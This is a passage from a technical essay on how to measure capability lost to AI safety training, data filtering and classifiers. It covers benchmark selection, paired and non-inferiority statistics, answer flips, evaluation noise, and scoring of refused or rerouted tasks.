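Qwen's GSM8K score fell by 16.7 points, a fifth of its original value, while its MMLU score fell by 2.1. Zhu and colleagues describe the decline in reasoning as slight, which is fair for MMLU but not for GSM8K. Some of the loss occurs even without exaggerated settings, since at $\lambda = 1$ GSM8K was already down 9.5 points and MMLU 1. Part of the GSM8K drop may be due to formatting, because an automatic scorer can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. Reading a sample of the answers marked wrong would show how much.

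Llama lost far less than Qwen. Its MMLU score hardly moved, and its GSM8K score rose by 3.6 points at $\lambda = 1$ before ending 2.3 points below where it began. At its normal strength, the same training therefore appears to improve Llama but substantially weaken Qwen. Qwen may have lost more because it started 25 points ahead in mathematics.

Another loss in Qwen appeared only in longer conversations. On MT-Bench, a judge model grades an opening answer and a follow-up answer out of 10. Between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 2$, Qwen's score for opening answers rose from 7.4 to 8.5, while its score for follow-ups fell from 7.0 to 5.6. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the training data, in which every conversation has a single turn. In one example, the model answered a puzzle about five coloured cars in a row of parking spaces, and the user then asked for the colours from last to first.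 The model replied with a general list of popular car colours. The other three models in this experiment ended with better follow-up scores than they started with, so this loss also depended on the model.

### A report of no loss

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025) report in *QA-LIGN* a large gain in safety with almost no loss of capability. They started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that another developer had tuned to comply with harmful requests. They taught it to draft an answer, criticise the draft and write a new one, and a judge model scored the results on up to 167 questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. After 100 training updates, the share of unsafe answers on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, had fallen from 91% to 34%. Accuracy on GSM8K had risen by 4.09%, and scores on two other tests had held steady or improved.

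Those two tests, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, are both multiple choice, so the case for no loss rests mainly on GSM8K. Zhu and colleagues' Llama model also gained on GSM8K at normal strength, but its score fell when they increased the strength, and 100 updates is a short training run. The choice of starting model may also have made the result look better. Dineen and colleagues trained a comparison model for 800 steps to prefer the answers of Meta's safety-trained Llama, and it scored within 0.15% of theirs on GSM8K. A likely explanation for two such different methods bringing the same gain is that the uncensored model had lost some mathematical ability and both methods helped it recover.

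The suite did not test coding, answering follow-up questions or following detailed instructions. Instruction following is a particular worry because this model has learned to write a draft and a critique before its answer. Dineen and colleagues did check for refusals of harmless requests and found few. Their results are good evidence that the method did not damage school mathematics, but the suite did not test most of the skills that declined in the other experiments.

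### When the benchmark decides the conclusion

The choice of benchmark also affects how much safety a developer seems to have gained in return for lost capability. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on harmless data and then gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts from four collections. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original model on prompts from SORRY-Bench but less safe on prompts from BeaverTails-Intent, even though the same classifier, Llama Guard, judged both sets.

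The result also depended on the evaluator. As Llama 3.2 1B trained on general instructions, Llama Guard flagged fewer of its answers as harmful, while an evaluator that counts compliance flagged more. Both can be right, since a model can answer an unsafe question with harmless information.

In one case, a loss of capability looked like a loss of safety. After Qwen3 4B learned to answer science questions with a single letter, it often answered unsafe prompts the same way. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. The most accurate version of this model had a harmfulness rate of 49%, compared with 27% for the original. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the coherence of a model's answers as well as their safety.

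They also tested SafeLoRA, a method that restricts the parameter changes made in fine-tuning to preserve earlier safety training. For each model and task, they picked the SafeLoRA version with the highest accuracy and the one with the fewest harmful answers. The table gives accuracy on the task, with the percentage of harmful answers in brackets.

| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
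|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 68.5 (6.9) | 67.8 (3.2) | 49.7 (2.5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | 74.1 (3.6) | 69.9 (6.7) | 67.7 (3.3) |
| Qwen3 8B, GSM8K | 76.8 (7.0) | 81.6 (5.9) | 71.0 (5.1) |
| Qwen3 8B, science | 77.7 (5.7) | 75.9 (9.7) | 67.8 (6.6) |

Someone who tested only Qwen on GSM8K could report a gain of almost 5 points. On the science questions, the same model became less accurate and less safe. For Llama on GSM8K, the last 0.7 points of safety came with an 18-point drop in accuracy.

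### Harmless neighbours of dangerous knowledge

When developers remove dangerous knowledge from a model, unintended losses are most likely in closely related subjects. General benchmarks are poor at detecting these losses. MMLU, for example, covers 57 subjects, so if the score on one subject of average size fell by 30 points, the overall score would fall by about half a point.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) uses a more sensitive design that divides knowledge into a "forget" set and a "retain" set. The aim was to make models as bad as possible at medicine, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping them close to the baseline in related areas such as biology. The filter worked on individual tokens because removing whole documents would have discarded a lot of harmless text along with a few medical passages. The tests covered text prediction, multiple-choice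 questions and free responses, so a loss that didn't show up in one format could still show up in another.

Filtering can weaken a model in one subject with little effect on neighbouring ones. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites ESM3-open, a model trained on proteins instead of ordinary text. Filtering made it much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but little worse on other proteins. However, vaccine designers also need to understand viral proteins, so some of the loss on them may be collateral.

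What a filter removes affects which tests are worth running. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering worked for knowledge related to biological threats, but earlier attempts to filter out toxic or generally harmful text had been less successful. The proposed explanation is that precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, whereas a model can be toxic without any precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. It also warns of filtering errors and damage to data quality. A filter on a broad domain removes more harmless material, so tests of neighbouring knowledge matter most where filtering works best.

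Unlearning, which removes knowledge from a model after pretraining, needs the same tests, but its baseline is easier to get because the developer already has the model from before the removal. To measure the effect of a filter, the developer has to pretrain another model on the unfiltered data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes an alternative that confines dangerous knowledge to a small group of parameters during training, so that developers can delete those parameters later. One training run then yields a model with the knowledge and a model without it, which developers could conveniently compare to measure collateral loss.

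### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open model. It did so before release because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears of AI-powered cyberattacks. Constantin reports that on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%.

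This 9.5-point drop is the intended loss, and Moonshot could measure it only because it had trained the uncut version. A comparison with the previous model, Kimi K3, which scored 33.3%, would have shown a gain of almost 48 points and hidden the effect of the cuts.

Collateral loss needs separate tests. Exploiting a flaw and repairing it both require ordinary programming skills, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why a program crashes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 61.2% on an internal test of long coding tasks, up from 55.95% for K3. But K3.1 Pro had much more post-training than K3, and the gains from that could outweigh any damage from the cuts. A fair test would give the cut and uncut versions the same programming tasks, including defensive ones such as finding and patching flaws. Outsiders can't do this with the released model alone, and Maier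 (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the announcement is a launch post, not a technical report.

### A minimal test suite

A small suite can cover most of the losses described above if each test has a different job.

| Test | Loss it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions, with room to fall | Forgotten facts |
| Mathematics or code with written solutions | Errors that build up over several steps |
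| Detailed instructions, some requiring long answers | Answers that are too short or ignore requirements |
| Conversations with follow-up questions | Failure to use what came earlier |
| Harmless questions close to any removed subject | Collateral loss of knowledge |
| The removed skill itself | The intended loss |
| Long agentic tasks | Small losses of reliability over many steps |

Harmless requests that sound dangerous belong in the suite as well, but evaluators should score refusals separately from wrong answers.

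In an agentic task, the model works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. These tests are slow and expensive, but people now use models this way for work that would take a skilled person a day or more. If a task has 100 steps and any error causes failure, a model that is 99.5% reliable at each step finishes 61% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable finishes 37% of the time. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the gap would be smaller in practice, but few short tests could detect a loss of half a percentage point per step. Zhu et al., Dineen et al. and Chen et al. all measured capability without a long agentic task.

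### Selective reporting

A good benchmark suite can still mislead readers if the developer reports only some of the results or averages them carelessly. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) describes a Qwen model whose GSM8K score fell from 93.0% to 1.1% after fine-tuning on medical questions. Across all the paper's experiments, 55 scores improved and 30 got worse, so the averages hid some of the large drops.

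*InstructReplay* (2026) offers a better summary, which gives the largest single decline along with the mean decline

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \max(0,\; G_k^0 - G_k)$$

where $G_k^0$ and $G_k$ are the scores on benchmark $k$ before and after training. An improvement counts as zero, so it can't cancel a loss elsewhere. The disadvantage is that chance drops count and chance rises do not, so $F$ will usually be a little above zero even for a model that has not changed.

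Zhu and colleagues' results for Qwen show how much the summary matters. They ran four tests, the three in the table above and a Chinese counterpart of MMLU that fell by 1.4 points. Between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 2$:

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Average change on MMLU and TruthfulQA only | gain of 1.3 points |
| Average change on all four tests | loss of 3.9 points |
| Mean decline $F$ | 5.0 points |
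| Largest single decline | 16.7 points |

Choosing the tests after seeing the scores can also make a loss look larger. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) openly left two common-sense tests out of its measure of forgetting because the scores on them had improved. This choice is defensible in a study of forgetting, but it raises the average loss. A developer who dropped the tests with the worst results without telling readers would make the loss look smaller. Developers can prevent both distortions by publishing the list of benchmarks before training begins and reporting every score afterwards.

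## How large must a difference be before it counts?

A model that scores 80% before a safety intervention and 79% after it may have lost some capability, or the benchmark may happen to include a few questions that suited it less well. A drop that isn't statistically significant can still reflect a real loss, but developers often report such a drop as no loss. To support that claim, they would have to show that any loss is smaller than some limit, which usually takes far more questions.

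Most of the calculations can use one example. Suppose a baseline model and a safer version of it answer the same 1,000 questions, and each gets 800 right. They disagree on 100 questions. Only the baseline gets 50 of these right, and only the safer model gets the other 50 right.

### Standard error and paired comparison

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the questions someone could have asked, and another 1,000 would give a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. For a model that scores $s$ on $n$ unrelated questions, it is

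$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

The standard error of an 80% score on 1,000 questions is 1.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, or about ±2.5 points.

The simplest way to compare two models is to combine their standard errors as $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$. In the example this gives 1.8 points, or an interval of ±3.5 points for the difference. But the formula treats the models as if they had sat different exams. A hard question tends to defeat both of them, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels when we subtract their results question by question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired comparison wherever two models have answered the same questions. If $b$ is the number of questions lost and $c$ the number gained, the loss and its standard error are

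$$d = \frac{b-c}{n} \qquad SE_d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n} - d^2\right)}$$

If 50 answers change from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.10/1000}$, or 1 point, and the 95% interval is about ±2 points. Pairing therefore cuts the uncertainty by almost half without adding questions. But it requires the result for each question, so an outsider who has only the two totals has to use the wider interval of ±3.5 points.

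### Why "no significant drop" proves little

A significance test calculates how likely a drop at least as large as the observed one would be if there were no real loss. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test that Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. The test ignores every question that the original and safer models both get right or both get wrong. If the safer model is no worse, each remaining question is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. With 100 such questions, at least 59 must be losses for the drop to be significant at the one-sided 5% level.

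Suppose there were 58 losses and 42 gains. The score has fallen by 1.6 points, and the developer can truthfully report no significant drop, but the same data are compatible with a true loss of up to 3.2 points.

A test's power is the chance that it detects a loss of a given size. If the safer model is 1 point worse, a test with 1,000 paired questions will detect the loss only 26% of the time, and one with 100 questions only 9%. A developer who wants to report no significant drop is therefore more likely to succeed with a small benchmark. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) guards against this by committing, before the results were in, not to treat a failure to find a difference as evidence that two models are equivalent.

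Large tests have the opposite problem, because even a trivial loss becomes statistically significant with enough questions. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions, with and without a change that saves memory by lowering the precision of some calculations. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points, a drop that chance alone would produce about once in 60,000 tries. That doesn't show whether a loss of 0.79 points matters in practice. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which examines how the software around a model affects its safety scores, reports one effect that was statistically significant but reliably smaller than 2 points, the smallest difference thought likely to affect a deployment decision.

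### Showing that a loss is small

Medical researchers face the same problem when a new drug is cheaper or has fewer side effects than the standard one, and they need to show that it isn't meaningfully worse. They use a non-inferiority test. Before the trial they fix a margin $M$, the largest loss they would accept. The test then assumes that the loss is at least $M$, and the data have to overturn that assumption. At the one-sided 5% level, they do so if

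$$d + 1.645 \times SE_d < M$$

In the worked example, the left-hand side is 0 + 1.645 × 1, or about 1.6 points. With 1,000 questions, we can show that the loss is under 2 points but not that it is under 1, even though the two models got the same score.

The number of paired questions needed depends on the margin and on $p$, the share of questions on which the models disagree:

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \, p}{M^2} = \frac{6.18 \times 0.10}{0.01^2} \approx 6{,}200$$

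The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, which means the safer model will pass 80% of the time if the two models are equally good. With 6,200 questions the standard error is 0.4 points, so the safer model passes if its observed loss is below about 0.34 points. Without pairing, the 0.10 becomes 0.32 (0.16 for each model), and the test needs about 19,800 questions per model.

| Margin | Paired questions | Questions per model if unpaired |
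|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 250 | 800 |
| 2 points | 1,550 | 4,950 |
| 1 point | 6,200 | 19,800 |
| 0.5 points | 24,700 | 79,100 |

These numbers apply when the intervention causes no loss in capability. If the true loss is half a point, only half of a 1-point margin remains, and the test needs about 24,700 paired questions.

Few benchmarks are that large. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, SWE-Bench Verified has 500, and MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions. A 1-point margin is therefore feasible mainly on tests of short factual answers, which are often the least sensitive to the losses that safety training causes.

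An equivalence test also requires that the model hasn't improved by more than the margin. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* used one with a margin of 5 points, on three tasks of 160 questions each and eight training runs. On extracting details from company filings, the estimated loss was 0.55 points and the model passed. On writing structured tool calls, the estimated loss was 3.5 points, and the interval based on variation between questions ran from 2.0 to 5.3. That interval excludes zero, so the loss is probably real, but it extends past the margin, so the model failed.

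### Questions lost and questions gained

In the worked example, the total stayed at 800 although 50 questions went from right to wrong. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls a change in either direction a flip. The paper studied models compressed by storing the parameters less precisely or deleting some of them, so that the models need fewer computing resources to run. Accuracy usually stayed within 2 points of the original, but in some cases up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

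Losses and gains can balance even though a random disturbance has more ways to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the model's top two options tending to be closer in probability when it was wrong, so that a small disturbance could swap them. After one kind of 4-bit compression, Llama 2 70B changed 13.2% of its wrong answers on MMLU and only 5.0% of its right ones, and enough of the changed wrong answers became right to offset the losses.

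Dutta and colleagues also found that models with many flips gave worse answers in free conversation. They argue that a compressed model should copy the original, so any flip is a fault. Safety training is supposed to change a model, so for safety training their argument applies only to harmless questions that the model answered correctly before and gets wrong afterward.

Researchers have since applied the method to post-training. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) count losses and gains separately because remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. After instruction tuning, they found low to moderate forgetting, mostly in culture and general knowledge, and substantial gains in mathematics. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* did a similar count for preference training. Over the eight runs, the extraction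 task had 22 losses and 15 gains, while the tool-call task had 45 losses and no gains. But the baseline got only 2 of the 160 tool calls wrong, so there was almost nothing to gain. Neither study isolates the effect of safety training, but anyone with question-level results from before and after it could make the same count.

Some flips don't reflect any change in the model. When Kübler and colleagues ran the unchanged Llama model a second time, 1.3% of its results flipped, and changing the hardware or serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%. These flips come from rounding error, which can tip a close choice between two words. Kübler and colleagues also tested two lower-precision versions with similar flip rates, 8.7% and 9.0%. The first lost no accuracy and the second lost 0.79 points, so the total number of flips is a poor guide to whether a model got worse. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026)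 describes newer work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the flips beyond those caused by restarts and similar changes.

Guessing can produce even more. Suppose both models in the worked example know the answers to the same 733 questions, each with four options, and guess at random on the other 267. Each will score about 80%. On average they will disagree on 100 questions, 50 in each direction, although they know the same answers. Harmon and colleagues correct for guessing, but their formula would remove only about 13 of the 50 losses. It assumes that a lucky guess turns into an error at the model's overall error rate, here 20%, but a model that guesses again will be wrong 75% of the time. Asking each question several times is safer, because a question the model used to get right nine times in ten and now gets right once in ten is a real loss.

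### Noise from answers, training and machines

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even though the setup was the same. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the difference between single runs of two models has a 95% interval of about ±4.2 points. Averaging ten runs of each model would narrow it to about ±1.3 points.

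Setting a model's temperature to zero should remove its randomness by making it always pick the most likely word, but scores still varied at zero in these experiments. One agent's success rate was 20.4% at zero, compared with 31.4% at its usual temperature. Miller advises against changing the temperature because the test would then measure a model that nobody uses.

Averaging several answers to each question makes smaller differences detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in paired comparisons, randomness in the answers usually matters more than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, pairing and averaging together reduced the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

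Training also adds randomness, because the order of the data and the starting values of some parameters depend on a number called the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same training with different seeds and tested the results on a fixed set of questions. The scores varied about twice as much as the ±3.4 points expected from a test of 1,000 questions. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, accuracy at sorting queries fell from about 94% to between 49% and 77%, depending on the seed, so a single training run could have shown a loss of anywhere from 17 to 45 points.

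More questions can't reduce the noise from retraining. If retraining the safer model typically moves its score by 2 points, showing that the average loss is under 1 point takes about 25 training runs, even with unlimited questions. A company deciding whether to release one particular model doesn't need these runs, because it can ignore the other models it might have trained. But a paper that recommends a training method has to account for how much those models vary, so it is a serious weakness that many published losses are based on a single training run.

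An agent's score also depends on the memory and processing power available during the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six different limits on these resources. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Under strict limits, the system shut some tasks down over a brief memory spike, while generous limits let the model install large software packages that would otherwise have crashed. Anthropic suggests being sceptical of any gap below 3 points unless the setups match. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, which Snorkel AI puts at 2 to 3 points either way for leading entries on the same benchmark. Both sources of error can affect a Terminal-Bench gap between two related models, such as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

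If a safety classifier delays every step a little, an agent may run out of time on a task it could have finished, and the loss will depend on how strict the time limit was. Terminal-Bench 4.0 now allows eight hours per task, and its remaining errors are largely refusals and answers that exceed the length limit. The two models being compared also need to attempt the same tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-Bench Verified problems for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. Depending on the results for the missing 23, a model's score on the full set could fall anywhere within a 4.6-point range.

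### Related questions and many benchmarks

The formulas so far assume that the questions are unrelated. DROP, the reading test on which GPT-3 lost points after RLHF, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. Bringing it back down to 0.44 would take about nine times as many passages. If the 1,000 questions in the worked example came in groups of ten, and a model always got all ten right or all ten wrong, they would give only as much information as 100 unrelated questions, and the interval would widen from ±2 points to ±6.

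Running more benchmarks raises the chance of a false alarm. If a developer tests a harmless intervention on 20 independent benchmarks at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test, but this also makes real losses easier to miss, which benefits a developer who wants to find none.

If the model must pass a non-inferiority test on every benchmark, no correction for multiple comparisons is necessary, because a single lucky pass is not enough. But each added benchmark makes a harmless intervention more likely to fail. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only an 11% chance of passing them all. To raise that to 80% with a 1-point margin, each benchmark would need about 13,400 paired questions.

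Kübler and colleagues suggest three ways to combine benchmarks to detect a loss. Pooling all the questions works best when the loss is spread widely, and testing the largest drop works best when it is confined to one benchmark. Fisher's method, which combines the p-values from the separate tests, is a compromise between the two. They report a loss if any of the three methods detects one, which could in theory triple the rate of false alarms. That seems acceptable when missing a loss is the greater worry.

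### Who should set the margin?

*PsychoSafe* (2026), which trains models to refuse with more psychological care, reports a fall of about 4 points on MMLU and calls it slight. The improvement in refusals may well justify the loss, but "slight" means little without a margin fixed beforehand. The margins researchers fix vary widely. *Safety Under Scaffolding* uses 2 points and also reports results for 1, 3 and 5. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* uses 5, which it describes as the researcher's judgment. It chose that margin partly so that a model with no loss would almost certainly pass. That is a sensible requirement for a test, but it is unrelated to how much loss a user can tolerate.

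The same margin in points can be strict or loose depending on the model's original score. A 2-point loss doubles the number of errors for a model that scores 98%, but increases it by only a fifteenth for one that scores 70%. Small losses also compound over long tasks, so a margin that looks strict for a single answer may be far too loose for an agent that takes a hundred steps.

In medicine, the drug maker and the regulator both have a say in the margin. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials To Establish Effectiveness* (2016) advises US drug makers on choosing one, and *The Non-Inferiority Margin*, a guide to trial design, calls the choice "a clinical and ethical judgment" that the regulator must accept before the trial begins. The choice starts from how much better the standard drug is than a placebo, since a margin as large as that whole benefit would let a useless drug pass. A similar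 check for AI would compare the margin with the progress from one model to the next. If a new model beats its predecessor by 4 points, a 5-point margin could allow a safety intervention that erases the entire improvement.

Developers benefit from a generous margin, so the people who rely on the model, or a regulator acting for them, are better placed to set it. They won't all agree, because a hospital and a games studio can tolerate different losses. Developers can also report the smallest margin their data would pass, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a different kind of test. In the worked example, that would be 1.6 points, which each reader could compare with their own limit. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cautions that a bound taken from the data in this way rules out larger effects but doesn't establish equivalence, because nobody decided in advance what would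 be small enough.

A model can pass the test after every safety update and still decline slowly. If each of five successive updates lowers the score by 0.9 points, and each passes with a 1-point margin against the previous version, the model ends up 4.5 points worse. Developers can catch this by keeping the original baseline and comparing every later version with it as well.

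## How should refused and rerouted tasks be scored?

When a classifier screens requests to a model, some benchmark tasks get no answer and others get an answer from a different model. An evaluator can count a refused task as a failure, credit the product with the other model's answer, or leave the task out. The choice matters most in subjects where the classifier often intervenes. On one science test, the choice of scoring method moved the same product from 2nd place to 94th.

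### One model with and without classifiers

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as two products, Claude Mythos 5 for a limited group of approved customers and Claude Fable 5 for general use. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, they have the same capabilities, but only Fable 5 has classifiers that can decline requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, lists the subjects these classifiers screen for: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI model engineering.

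This is close to an ideal baseline for measuring a classifier's effect. Because the two products share their parameters, differences between training runs can't affect the comparison. But they also share their safety training, so the comparison leaves out any capability that the safety training removed.

What happens to a flagged request depends on how the user reaches the model. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic's own apps automatically send the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and show the user a message about the switch. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done a task.

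Developers who use the model through Anthropic's API get a refusal by default. The API marks it as a successful response, with "refusal" as the reason for stopping, and names the classifier responsible. A test script that checks only for errors could record this as an ordinary wrong answer. Developers can have Anthropic's servers retry the request on another model, retry it from their own side with Anthropic's software, or write their own retry code. The same task can therefore end in a refusal for one developer and a good answer from Opus 4.8 for another.

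### The paired scores

Anthropic published scores for both products in its system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Fable 5's scores include answers from Opus 4.8.

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a desktop computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
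| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| ProgramBench (rebuilding a program) | 84–93 | not reported | 79–88 |

The classifiers made almost no difference to the first three. On SWE-bench Pro, sending about 3% of tasks to Opus 4.8 could produce the 0.3-point gap, but chance alone could too.

In ProgramBench, a model gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write code that behaves the same way. The ranges in the table cover one to five working sessions per task. Anthropic reported no score for Fable 5 because its cybersecurity classifiers block this kind of task. Fable 5 would have scored about 5 points less than Mythos 5 if Opus 4.8 had done all the tasks instead, and zero if every refusal had counted as a failure. An average of only the reported pairs leaves out this loss.

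In the card, Anthropic also gives only Mythos 5's scores for a set of biology problems, the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. Science questions caused most of Fable 5's fallbacks in tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, so the four complete pairs of scores probably understate the loss. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic keeps Fable 5's prompts for 30 days, which would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

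### Why did Terminal-Bench fall by more than expected?

Terminal-Bench shows the largest drop of the four, and Anthropic gives enough detail to examine it. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a classifier flagged something and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. Suppose these had been a random fifth of the trials, and Opus 4.8 had done as well on them as it does on average. Fable 5 would then have scored

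$$0.791 \times 88.0 + 0.209 \times 82.7 \approx 86.9$$

It scored 84.3. Random fallback explains only 1.1 points of the 3.7-point loss, which leaves 2.6.

Chance could account for the rest. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 each had 445 trials, five at each of 89 tasks, and Fable 5's 20.9% corresponds to 93 of 445 trials. If the trials were independent, the standard error of the 2.6-point shortfall would be about 2.1 points. The true standard error is probably smaller, because the models attempted the same tasks. Even with half the variance, it would be 1.5 points, and the shortfall would still not be significant at the 5% level.

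If the shortfall is real, it must come from which trials the classifiers flagged or from the switch between models. Assume that the two products do equally well on unflagged trials. The expected loss is then

$$r(M-O) \;+\; r\big[(M_r-O_r)-(M-O)\big] \;+\; r(O_r-X_r)$$

where

- $r$ is the share of trials that fall back;
- $M$ and $O$ are the average scores of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on the whole benchmark;
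- $M_r$ and $O_r$ are the scores each would get on the flagged trials if it did them from start to finish;
- $X_r$ is the score on those trials when Fable 5 starts and Opus 4.8 finishes.

The first term is the 1.1 points from random fallback. The second is the effect of selection, which is positive if Opus 4.8 lags further behind on flagged trials than on other trials. The third is the effect of the handover.

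Selection alone could explain the shortfall. All 3.7 points would have to come from a fifth of the trials, so Opus 4.8 would have to trail Mythos 5 by almost 18 points on those and by only 2 on the others. The difference between the two gaps is large but not absurd, since the classifiers target cybersecurity, where the strongest models may have their biggest lead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next release, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed the newer Opus 5 on almost all its cybersecurity tests.

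The handover could raise or lower the score. Opus 4.8 takes over a half-finished job and a plan it didn't make, which might lead to mistakes, but it might also do better than it would have alone by building on what the stronger model got right. Anthropic could check whether the handover or the choice of tasks explains the result, because it also ran Opus 4.8 alone on the same 89 tasks. If Opus 4.8 alone did about as badly on the flagged tasks as Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 did together, the likely cause is that those tasks were harder to begin with. If it did clearly better alone, the handover lowered the score.

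In the September release, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 harder tasks, while Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Opus 5 scored 52.3%. If trials fell back to Opus 5 at random and it did as well on them as usual, 59% of all trials would have had to fall back to produce Fable's 5.1-point loss. That seems too many, but the noise is again large. Combining the standard errors gives a 95% interval for the loss of roughly 0.3 to 9.9 points. For the earlier versions, Anthropic reports 45% for Mythos 5 and 42% for Fable 5 on the same benchmark. Fable has trailed Mythos in all three Terminal-Bench comparisons, so the loss is probably real, though its size and cause are uncertain.

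### What each scoring rule measures

Suppose the classifiers flag a share $r$ of the tasks. The main model gets a fraction $a$ of the remaining tasks right, and the fallback model gets a fraction $b$ of the flagged ones right. Evaluators then have four scores to choose from:

| Score | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| No classifiers | measured directly | What can the model do? |
| Answered-only | $a$ | How well does it do on the tasks it is allowed to finish? |
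| Blended | $(1-r)a + rb$ | What does the product deliver with fallback? |
| Refusal-as-failure | $(1-r)a$ | What does a developer without fallback receive? |

Vals AI, an independent testing company, published both blended and refusal-as-failure scores for Fable 5. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score on the company's overall index of economically useful tasks only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the GPQA Diamond score from 93.18% to 55.56%.

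The two GPQA scores also set limits on how many questions Fable 5 refused. The 37.6-point difference between them is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right, so Fable 5 refused at least 37.6%. It answered 55.6% correctly, so it refused at most 44.4%. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer was therefore at least 89%, which means the low score reflects refusals rather than ignorance of science. With fallback, the score is 93.2%, close to the 94.1% Anthropic measured for Mythos 5, so the loss almost disappears.

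Fable 5 is a poor choice for a chemistry teacher whose software has no fallback, and a good one for a teacher who uses it in Anthropic's app. Its scores with and without the fallback are both accurate, but a single leaderboard position can reflect only one of them.

Counting refusals as failures lowers the score most where the fallback model does well. On Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis recorded a blended score of 53%, with fallback on 9% of tasks. Opus 4.8, the fallback model, scored about 46% on its own. If it did equally well on the flagged questions, it supplied about 4 points of the blended score, and counting refusals as failures would leave about 49%. On GPQA, where Opus 4.8 gets nearly everything right, almost every refusal counted as a failure would be a question that fallback could have answered correctly.

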